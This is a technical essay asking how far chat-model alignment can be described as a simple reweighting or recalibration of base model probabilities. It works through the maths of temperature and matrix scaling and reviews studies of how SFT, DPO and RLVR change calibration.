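# How much of chat model alignment is a recalibration of base model outputs

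## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train the same network further, on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers are better, to produce a chat model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Much of the literature calls this second phase alignment, meaning that it fits the model to the job of answering people. The word has a broader meaning in AI safety. How much of the difference between the two models could be reproduced by leaving the base model unchanged and adjusting its output probabilities with a simple rule? Statisticians do something similar when they recalibrate a forecaster's probabilities, for example by lowering 80% to 60% when it rains on only 60% of the days given an 80% chance.

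In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush and continues with statements about other politicians, such as that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida that year and John McCain was a senator for Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, replies with a full sentence naming Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models name the right president, but their outputs differ in format and in where they end.

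Base models also drift in other ways. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that a base model given a question usually repeats it, produces further questions, adds background, or answers in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. In a slide from a University of Washington course (2026), a base model continues a question about 2+2 with "Four", then a joke about differentiating the number, then a passage in Chinese about catching up with light. The models are not malfunctioning when they do this, since pre-training optimizes for likely text and correctness is only incidental, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position*. Textbooks print wrong answers on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation of an exam question.

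### From next-token prediction to chat

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama-2). The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

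Because the softmax exponentiates logits, adding a number to a token's logit is equivalent to multiplying its probability by the exponential of that number and then renormalizing. For example, adding log 4 (about 1.39) to the third logit above raises that token's probability from 0.09 to 0.28, while the first candidate stays 2.7 times as likely as the second. This is a reweighting, which means multiplying the probabilities by non-negative weights and dividing by the total so that they sum to one again.

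In pre-training, developers adjust the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over trillions of tokens of text, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. The objective is still next-token prediction, but Chan and colleagues note three changes: each example pairs an instruction with a good response, special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and only the response tokens count towards the loss.

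Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such judgements, then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods use judgements of whole responses, whereas SFT scores one token at a time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also rewards whole responses, but the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests.

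*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for a fully open family of models, in the order SFT, DPO, RLVR. After pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the base model was trained on another 100 billion tokens in a "midtraining" stage, which deliberately included instruction data and traces of step-by-step reasoning. So a recent base model may already have had some chat training. If it is close to its chat version, that is weaker evidence about what plain text alone can teach than it would be for a base model without such a stage.

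### Calibration and the distance between models

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a model falls short, they use the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its share of the n predictions:

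ECE = Σ (n(m) / n) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right, and answers another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

A low ECE does not prove knowledge. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling rainy days from dry ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about text, noting that a model that spread its probability evenly over all strings would pass the paper's test of calibration.

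What counts as a prediction also matters. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token (A, B, C or D), and that token's probability is the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to define for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to each question, group them by meaning, and treat the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

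Calibration compares a model with the world, while the usual measure for comparing two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(y) − log p(y) over responses y drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when q often produces responses that are rare under p. Lambert warns that it is not a true metric, although people call it a distance. The order of the distributions matters. If q is (0.9, 0.1) and p is (0.5, 0.5), KL(q‖p) is 0.37 and KL(p‖q) is 0.51. The penalty in RLHF is a KL divergence, and Lin and colleagues use the same quantity to see how far tuning has moved a model at each position in a response.

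### Why unrestricted reweighting is empty

Write p(y|x) for the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the chat model's. Then

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × [q(y|x) / p(y|x)].

The bracket is a non-negative weight, so the chat model is a reweighting of the base model. This is true of any two distributions with the same support, meaning the same set of outputs with non-zero probability. A softmax gives every token some probability, so even a model that gave irrelevant answers to every question would be a reweighting of Llama.

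Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) built a method on this identity in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They treat the logarithm of the bracket as an implicit reward, and note that any fine-tuned model is the exact solution of a reinforcement-learning problem with that reward and a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. (The average of the logarithm over the chat model's responses is KL(q‖p), so the divergence measures how strong the reweighting has to be.) They then take the bracket from a small chat model and its small base, and multiply a large base model's probabilities by it. This reweights the large model's outputs, but computing the weights requires running two more neural networks at every token, and those weights contain everything the chat training contributed.

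"It is only reweighting" therefore has content only if the weights are simple. What matters is what they may depend on. From the tightest restriction to the loosest:

- One temperature: a single number divides all the logits in every context, which sharpens or flattens the distribution and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.
- Fixed weights per token: every token in the vocabulary has its own multiplier, the same in every context, so that "Thank" gets the same boost wherever it might come.
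- A linear map of the logits: each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant, so that a high score for one token can raise another.
- Token weights that depend on context: the multiplier for "Thank" can be large at the start of a reply and close to one in the middle.
- Weights on whole responses: each finished response has a single multiplier, which might reflect how highly a reader would rate it.

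With Llama-2's vocabulary, the first three have 1, 32,000 and slightly more than a billion adjustable numbers. The last two have no fixed limit. If the weights can depend on the context in any way, they can reproduce any chat model, and the claim is empty again. When the weights are that flexible, we have to ask how hard they are to compute or describe.

A rule that weights whole responses can be easy to state but very hard to apply. Take the rule "Double the weight of every response that ends in a correct answer." A language model writes one token at a time, so applying this rule to the first token requires knowing, for each candidate token, the average weight of the complete responses the base model would write after it. That means working out in advance which openings tend to lead to correct answers. The sum over all responses is also intractable in Mitchell and colleagues' method, so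 they use an approximation that renormalizes at every token.

### Two senses of recalibration

"Recalibration" can mean making a model's probabilities match frequencies. It can also mean transforming a model's outputs the way a post-hoc calibrator does, with a small function fitted after training, whatever the function is for. The claim about chat models uses the second meaning, and a recalibration in this sense can make a model worse calibrated. For example, suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, on questions where A is right 70% of the time. Cubing both probabilities and renormalizing, which is the same as setting the temperature to one third, raises A's probability to 0.93, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

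Something like this seems to happen in practice, at least for the loss of calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pre-trained model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes the loss to post-training in general, SFT and RLHF together. Nakkiran and colleagues separate the two stages by comparing Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO model is badly miscalibrated, while the SFT model stays closer to the base.

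Mathematical results give a reason to expect calibration in base models, and they connect the two senses. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every string above a certain threshold by a factor s and renormalizing. The magnitude of the cross-entropy loss's slope at s = 1 equals the model's miscalibration at that threshold. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and thorough pre-training should already have made such a simple improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a more general version for reweightings that raise or lower the probability of the model's most likely answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer. A model is perfectly calibrated in its confidence on a set of questions exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss on them.

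So if preference tuning were a reweighting of this kind, it could not make a calibrated base model better at predicting the reference answers. It would have to serve some other purpose, such as raising ratings. Overconfidence in chat models also doesn't show whether the reweighting is simple or complicated, since either can cause it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

People often conflate the reweighting claim with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is older and better known. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model, and tested this with 1,000 examples.

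Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that the hypothesis relies on terms with no precise definition, such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", which has let supporters and critics argue past each other. They restate it as the claim that a short program with access to the pre-trained model can reach high performance on many difficult tasks. Only the program's length matters, whether it fine-tunes the model on a little data, adds a few parameters or supplies a prompt.

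That claim is about how much information the change takes, while the reweighting claim is about where the change acts and what form it has. Either can be true without the other. A prompt of a few hundred words contains very little information, yet it alters the computation throughout the network, and the resulting probabilities need not be a simple function of those the model gives for the question alone. Conversely, a linear map of Llama-2's logits changes only the outputs, but at two bytes per number it could hold about two gigabytes. Reweighting whole responses also doesn't fit the wording of Zhou and colleagues, because weights that favour correct proofs over incorrect ones change what the model gets right as well as the format of its answers.

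Neither claim is quantified. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to the early evidence for the hypothesis, which came from tuning models on a few examples or prompting them with a few. It argues that these results show superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but don't measure what share of alignment is superficial.

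## What post-hoc calibrators change

A post-hoc calibrator takes the logits of a finished classifier and passes them through a small function before the softmax. Developers fit the function on labelled examples that they kept out of training, choosing the numbers that give the lowest cross-entropy loss, and leave the network itself alone. Guo and colleagues compared three such functions. If z(i) is the old logit of class i, the new logit is:

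- z(i) / T in temperature scaling, with one positive number T for all classes;
- w(i) × z(i) + b(i) in vector scaling, with a scale and a bias for each class;
- Σ W(i,j) × z(j) + b(i) in matrix scaling, where the sum runs over all classes j.

Temperature scaling is the special case of vector scaling in which every scale is 1/T and every bias is zero, as *probly* (2026) notes. Vector scaling is itself the special case of matrix scaling in which each class's new logit depends only on its original logit. In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and each bias acts as a fixed weight on its token.

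Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a temperature of one half doubles them and gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Neither changes the order of the tokens. Adding a bias of 3 to the last token changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, which makes that token the most likely at 0.67. Scaling a single logit can also change the order. Multiplying the original second logit by 3 makes the second token the most likely at 0.71.

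Matrix scaling can make one token's boost depend on the other tokens' logits. Suppose the new third logit is the sum of all three old ones. If the old logits are 2, 1 and 0, the new third logit is 3, the same as with a bias of 3. If they are 0, 0 and 1, the third logit stays at 1, so the third token gets no boost, whereas the bias would still multiply its weight by about 20.

This flexibility helped little on the image and document classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested. One of their networks sorted small photographs into 100 classes with an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling cut that to 1.3%. Vector scaling did the same, but its fitted scales were nearly equal, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted, with 10,100 parameters to fit from 5,000 examples. With 1,000 classes it failed to converge. *The Well-Tempered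 Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) reports that later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by penalizing large or erratic weights. Data is probably less scarce for language models, since every token of text is an example, but a matrix for Llama-2's vocabulary has a billion parameters.

### What temperature leaves in place

Temperature divides all logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. A program that always picks the most likely token therefore writes the same text at every temperature, and a model's score on multiple-choice questions doesn't change. This limits what temperature can do for chat behaviour. If a base model's most likely continuation of a question is to repeat it, lowering the temperature makes the repetition more likely. Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the repetition and the alternatives, but the repetition is still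 the most likely continuation.

Changing a chat model's temperature cannot change which answer it ranks first. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, when they fitted a temperature to a chat model so that its probabilities would match those of its base. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 while the chat model ranks B first. Any finite temperature leaves B above one half, so the closest match is an even split, and the fitted temperature grows without bound. With more than two answers, the fitted temperature can stay finite, for example when the base model's top answer is a close second for the chat model.

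Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is effectively the only linear calibrator that always keeps the top token. Any matrix scaling that preserves the top token for every possible set of logits consists of a temperature plus a number added to all logits alike, which the softmax cancels. A nonlinear calibrator can be more flexible and still keep the order, for instance if a neural network chooses a different temperature for each input.

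The guarantee covers single tokens but not whole responses. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it continues in one of two ways, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and after "No" it always continues the same way. The three complete responses have probabilities 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40, so the "No" response is the most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, applied token by token as chat software does, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31, and a "Yes" response is now the most likely. Applying the same temperature to whole responses, by squaring their probabilities and renormalizing, would raise "No" to 0.47.

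Mattei and Loureiro give a related example in which raising the token-level temperature makes the complete text less random over part of the temperature range. They note that software does not apply temperature to whole responses because doing so requires an intractable sum over all possible texts. Mitchell and colleagues' method would also require such a sum.

### Calibration as the absence of a useful reweighting

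The statistician D. R. Cox seems to have been the first to use temperature scaling, in 1958, as a test of calibration. He fitted the inverse temperature to forecasts of yes-or-no events and checked whether it was 1. If it is not, some other temperature predicts the events better than the original forecasts, so the forecasts must be miscalibrated.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from temperatures to all functions of the forecast. A loss is proper if forecasting an event's true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper. The paper shows that, for a strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when applying a function to its forecasts can't lower the expected loss.

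To see why, collect all the cases in which a model is 70% confident. If it is right in 70% of them, properness makes 0.7 the best single number for the whole collection. If it is right in only 60%, its expected log loss there is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.023, to about 0.673, and changes nothing elsewhere. This reduction is the KL divergence between the true frequencies (0.6, 0.4) and the forecast (0.7, 0.3). Lowering the forecast further, to 0.5, would raise the loss to 0.693.

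Real models are calibrated only approximately, so Błasiok and colleagues also bound one quantity by the other. They allow adjustments that vary gently, so that two forecasts 0.1 apart get adjustments that differ by at most 0.1, and call the largest possible drop in squared error the post-processing gap. They measure miscalibration by a smooth calibration error, which resembles ECE but needs no bins. Then

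(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

A forecaster that always predicts 0.7 and is right 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1. Adjusting its predictions could reduce its squared error from 0.25 to 0.24, and this gap of 0.01 exactly equals the lower bound. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy when the adjustments are made to the logits. A model is therefore nearly calibrated if simple adjustments can barely reduce its loss.

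Nakkiran and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence for language models. It holds for any rule that sorts responses into groups, such as grouping by meaning. Let c be the total probability of the most likely group for a given question. Each reweighting multiplies the probability of every response in that group by exp(τ(c)), where τ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then renormalizes. The model is calibrated for the grouping exactly when none of these reweightings lowers the loss.

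In the 70% case, the useful reweighting multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by 9/14 and then renormalizes. Confidence falls to 0.6, and the probabilities of the other answers grow by a third. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer do not change, and the loss falls by the same 0.023 as before. A different grouping, such as by the language of the reply, has its own family of reweightings, and a model can be calibrated for one grouping but not another.

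The paper's appendix proves a more general result that bears on chat tuning. It concerns changes that give each response a score and multiply its probability by the exponential of some multiple of that score. Such a change can lower the loss if and only if the model's responses and the actual text have different average scores. For example, suppose the score is 1 for replies that open with thanks and 0 for all others. If 2% of replies in both the training text and the model's output open with thanks, making these openings more or less likely can't improve the model's predictions of that text, and raising their share to 30% would worsen them.

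The same boost could improve predictions of a different collection of text, such as example dialogues in which 30% of replies open with thanks. A bias correction for changed class frequencies works this way. Calibration is always relative to a body of text, so a simple reweighting may help a base model predict a helpful assistant's replies even if none can improve its predictions of web pages.

### Why pre-training should calibrate a base model

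Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, a proper loss, but that does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a classifier that must fit an S-shaped curve. They draw one class evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to one half to 1, and the best S-shaped curve is badly miscalibrated. Adjusting the curve's output would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce the adjusted curve.

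Nakkiran and colleagues argue that large language models escape this problem. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no useful reweighting of its outputs exists. They then assume that pre-training leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn, so if a simple change to the output probabilities would have lowered the loss, training should have found it. Kalai and colleagues need a similar assumption for their single rescaling factor. They assume that the model is powerful enough to approximate the rescaling and that training reaches a local minimum.

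The support for this assumption is partly informal. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers can compute a simple adjustment, so developers who could gain from one would have added layers and trained again. They also prove a version for an idealized form of training that minimizes squared error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If an adjustment adds at most one unit, the trained model cannot have a gap above λ, because training would already have included any adjustment that reduced the error by more than λ. The smooth calibration error is then at most the square root of λ. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a guarantee for another restricted case, training with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Nobody has proved that the training of a large language model behaves like either of these two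 cases.

The assumption also has to be about the loss on new data, which is why Guo and colleagues could find such overconfident networks even though these were also trained to minimize cross-entropy. Their developers trained them on a small dataset many times over and cared about the error rate. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, and many make only about one pass over their data.

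Even so, the evaluation questions have to resemble the pre-training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most frequent answer in the text is often wrong.

### Predicting one's own answer

The remaining step concerns which reweightings are easy to learn. Like any weights on whole responses, they have to act through the next-token probabilities. Suppose a base model is asked for the capital of Australia, and 70% of its responses mean Canberra and 30% mean Sydney. To cut its confidence to 60%, each response that means Canberra needs the multiplier m = 9/14. The weight for each candidate token is then

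1 + (m − 1) × g,

where g is the probability that a response beginning with the text so far and that token will end up meaning Canberra.

At the start of the reply, "Canberra" has g = 1 and a weight of 0.64, while "Sydney" has g = 0 and a weight of 1. "The" leaves the answer open, so it has g = 0.7 and a weight of 0.75. After renormalization, the probability of "Canberra" falls by a seventh, that of "Sydney" rises by a third, and that of "The" doesn't change. If the reply begins with "The capital is", the correction happens at the next token instead.

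So the network needs g for every candidate token, and it needs the overall figure of 70% before it writes anything, because m depends on that figure. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these probabilities are available, a small circuit on top of the model can compute the reweighted next-token probabilities. The reweighting is therefore easy to represent, and they conjecture that it is also easy to learn.

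A base model should therefore be calibrated for a grouping of answers if it can predict the distribution of its own answer before writing it, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. This condition holds automatically for a multiple-choice question, because the logits of A, B, C and D already give that distribution. It plausibly holds for a short factual question, however the reply is worded. It tends to fail when the model reasons step by step through a mathematics problem, because the answer depends on computation the model does only as it writes out its working.

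The test of this condition used five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a few words, in a full sentence, or after reasoning, with 50 responses sampled per problem. A small add-on to the same model learned to produce the final answers directly from the question, and the test measured how far the add-on's distribution was from the model's own. The models whose answers the add-on predicted well were also well calibrated. The large errors came from the step-by-step runs and from the smallest model writing sentences. This fits the theory, but with 15 combinations on one dataset, the result depends mostly on the contrast between reasoning and immediate answers, which could differ in calibration for other reasons. Measurements on a wider range of base and chat models also fit the theory.

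Long texts are another case where a gain is possible but hard to achieve. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's generations, a measure of their randomness, with the model's log loss on human text. The two should match, but as generations grow longer, the entropy per step rises and the quality falls. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger models accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

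When a model's entropy exceeds its log loss, applying a temperature slightly below 1 to the probabilities of whole responses would lower the loss, a one-parameter improvement that pre-training missed. But applying that temperature token by token requires estimating how random the rest of the text will be after each candidate token. Cao proves that one can reduce a model's entropy without raising its log loss, given a tool that predicts the future entropy of text. The usual way to reduce entropy, cutting off unlikely tokens when sampling, doesn't require this prediction, but it raises the log loss.

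### Why the argument stops at a reward

All of this depends on the loss being proper, and a reward for correct answers is not. Take a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability c and earns one point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c.

Cross-entropy is lowest at c = 0.6, but the reward keeps rising until c = 1, where the model always answers A and is still right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty lowers the best value of c, to 0.92 when the base is calibrated and the penalty weight is 0.1. This value depends on the penalty weight and need not match the true frequency.

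Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not predict that models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR will be calibrated, although their theory does not rule it out. Supervised fine-tuning still minimizes cross-entropy, so the argument can apply to it, with the example responses in place of the pre-training text.

The outcome also depends on which behavior the reward reinforces. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several responses to each question and adds a term to the usual correctness reward to make agreement among the responses track whether they are right, so that wrong answers do not gain support just because several responses agree.

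Losing calibration is not always a fault. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the errors of a calibrated base model, which implies that a language model that never errs must be miscalibrated in their sense. For example, a model that says "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have guessed may use that phrase far more often than it appears in its training text.

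## Does one temperature undo what preference tuning does to confidence?

The simplest explanation for overconfidence in chat models is that preference tuning multiplies all the logits by roughly the same number. If that were all it did, dividing the logits by that number would restore the base model's confidence.

An early experiment came close to this result. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a chat model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three sets of test questions. They attributed the problem to reinforcement learning, which tends to collapse a model's predictions onto whatever earns the most reward. They also cited an earlier finding that, on gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.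 However, this was a quick side experiment in a paper about base models, and they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature can fix.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed the same loss of calibration the following year. Developers have published little on calibration since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the current evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who mainly study models with public weights.

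### How much calibration each stage costs

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format, the researchers ran each chat model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with the chat template added. The template is the set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

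The average ECE was 6.2% for the base models, 19.3% for the chat models with the plain prompt and 22.0% for the chat models with the template. Training therefore accounts for 13.1 points of the 15.8-point rise, and the template for the other 2.7.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 5.7% to 10.9%, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose from 6.2% to 42.1%. The Gemma chat model was right on 58% of the questions, so its ECE is about what it would be if the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. In all three families, ECE rose at least about twice as much for the smaller model as for the larger one.

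In the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, most of the damage to calibration appeared with DPO, while the SFT model stayed closer to the base. Luo and colleagues tested successive stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. DPO again caused a large increase in ECE, from 14.9% after SFT to 25.1%, while RLVR left it almost unchanged at 25.2%.

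SFT minimizes cross-entropy, which favours calibration, but only on text like its own examples. Most of those examples don't resemble medical questions with a one-letter answer, which may help explain the 14.9% after SFT. The base model was probably not perfectly calibrated either. Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.5% on the same test for the base version of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Tülu 3's base model.

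RLVR seems to add overconfidence on the kind of problem it trains on. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a common RLVR algorithm and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 31.2% to 36.2%. The model was therefore already very overconfident before RLVR, which added only five percentage points.

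The two results differ possibly because Luo and colleagues asked for a single letter with no working, whereas RLVR mostly rewards reasoned answers. The amount of training could also matter.

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers causes this rise in confidence, because the reward keeps increasing as the model puts more probability on its best answer. Their proof has the probability collapsing onto one response, although any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward. When a model is already overconfident, an update that makes it more accurate also raises its confidence further, at least if more confident responses are more often right.

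Their remedy is to have the model state its confidence as a number after its answer, and to reward that number separately from the reasoning. Average ECE across five mathematics benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 12.8%, with the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR. So a model can gain accuracy from RLVR and still report its confidence fairly well. This doesn't show that its token probabilities are less sharp, because the method trains the stated confidence and still trains the reasoning with the usual reward.

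### Why reasoned answers behave differently

For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability of one token, and a temperature changes it directly. If the model writes out its working first, the probability of the final answer token is a much poorer measure of confidence. Once the working has reached "so x = 12", the model will write 12 as its answer with near certainty, whether or not the working is sound. Researchers therefore measure confidence by how often sampled solutions agree.

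Measured like this, written reasoning can make a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and this was about as true of small models as of large ones. When the same base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On the easier set, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak lead over the others. If 60% of the sampled solutions agree on an answer, and such answers are right nearly every time, the model's confidence is about 40 percentage points too low.

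This fits the explanation of why pre-training calibrates base models, which applies only if the model can predict its own answer before it writes anything. The chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier mathematics problems and overconfident on the harder ones, which came mostly from competitions. Correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1 and correcting overconfidence takes one above 1, so no single temperature can do both.

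Temperature can also change accuracy when a model reasons before answering, which it doesn't do for multiple-choice letters. A higher temperature during generation makes the reasoning more erratic, and this can change which final answer is most common, as well as how often it appears.

Even without step-by-step reasoning, measured overconfidence depends heavily on the form of the answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a DPO-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The model's ECE was 33.5% when it chose among lettered options, but 7.4% when it answered trivia questions in its own words and the researchers grouped its sampled answers by meaning. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how overconfident a chat model is in ordinary use.

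### Fitting the temperature where two models agree

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues found a way to use the base model instead, and it also gives a direct test of the one-temperature account. For multiple-choice questions, the method has four steps:

1. Give both models the same questions and record their probabilities for the options. Nobody needs to know which options are correct.
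2. Keep only the questions on which both models rank the same option first.
3. Find the temperature T that brings the chat model's probabilities on these questions as close as possible to the base model's, by minimizing the average KL divergence KL(base ‖ chat at temperature T).
4. Use this T for all of the chat model's answers, including those on which the models disagree.

The second step matters because the base model's confidence applies to its own answer. If the base model gives A 60% and the chat model chooses B, the 60% estimates how often A is right, so it is the wrong target for the chat model's confidence in B.

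Keeping the questions on which the models disagree would usually make the chat model underconfident. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the questions, and on those the chat model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30%. The chat model's overall accuracy is then 4 points higher (20% of 20 points). If the base model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a chat model with the same average confidence would be underconfident by 4 points.

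Disagreements can also push the fitted temperature to infinity, as the last section showed for two options. With more options, the best temperature for a single question is infinite whenever the average of the chat model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. For example, suppose the base model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the chat model's logits are 0, 4, 0 and 0. The weighted average is 0.4 and the plain average is 1, so the chat model gets closest to the base model at an infinite temperature, which gives all four options equal probability. If its logits are 2, 3, 0 and 0 instead, the averages are 1.7 and 1.25, and the best temperature is about 3.8. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for the chat model Yi-1.5-9B using only questions where it disagreed with its base model, the temperature kept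 climbing to a very high value. Fitting on questions where the two models agreed gave a much lower temperature.

The method works well on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, it reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, and that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 12.9% to 7.8%. Temperatures fitted with the correct answers did slightly worse for these two models, at 9.7% and 8.4%, probably because they were fitted on few labelled questions.

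Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, however, so these results don't show how well one temperature per model would work. Some of the remaining error may also be noise, since they computed the ECE for each subject separately, and ECE tends to be too high on small samples. On MedMCQA, where they used one temperature for the whole test, the error fell from about 20% or more to 3.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 3.5% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

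More flexible calibrators did no better than a single temperature. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on MedMCQA, vector scaling left an error of 4.1% and matrix scaling 4.4%. If the chat model had simply shifted probability toward option A, vector scaling could have corrected this with a bias term, which a single temperature lacks, but the results show no sign of such a shift.

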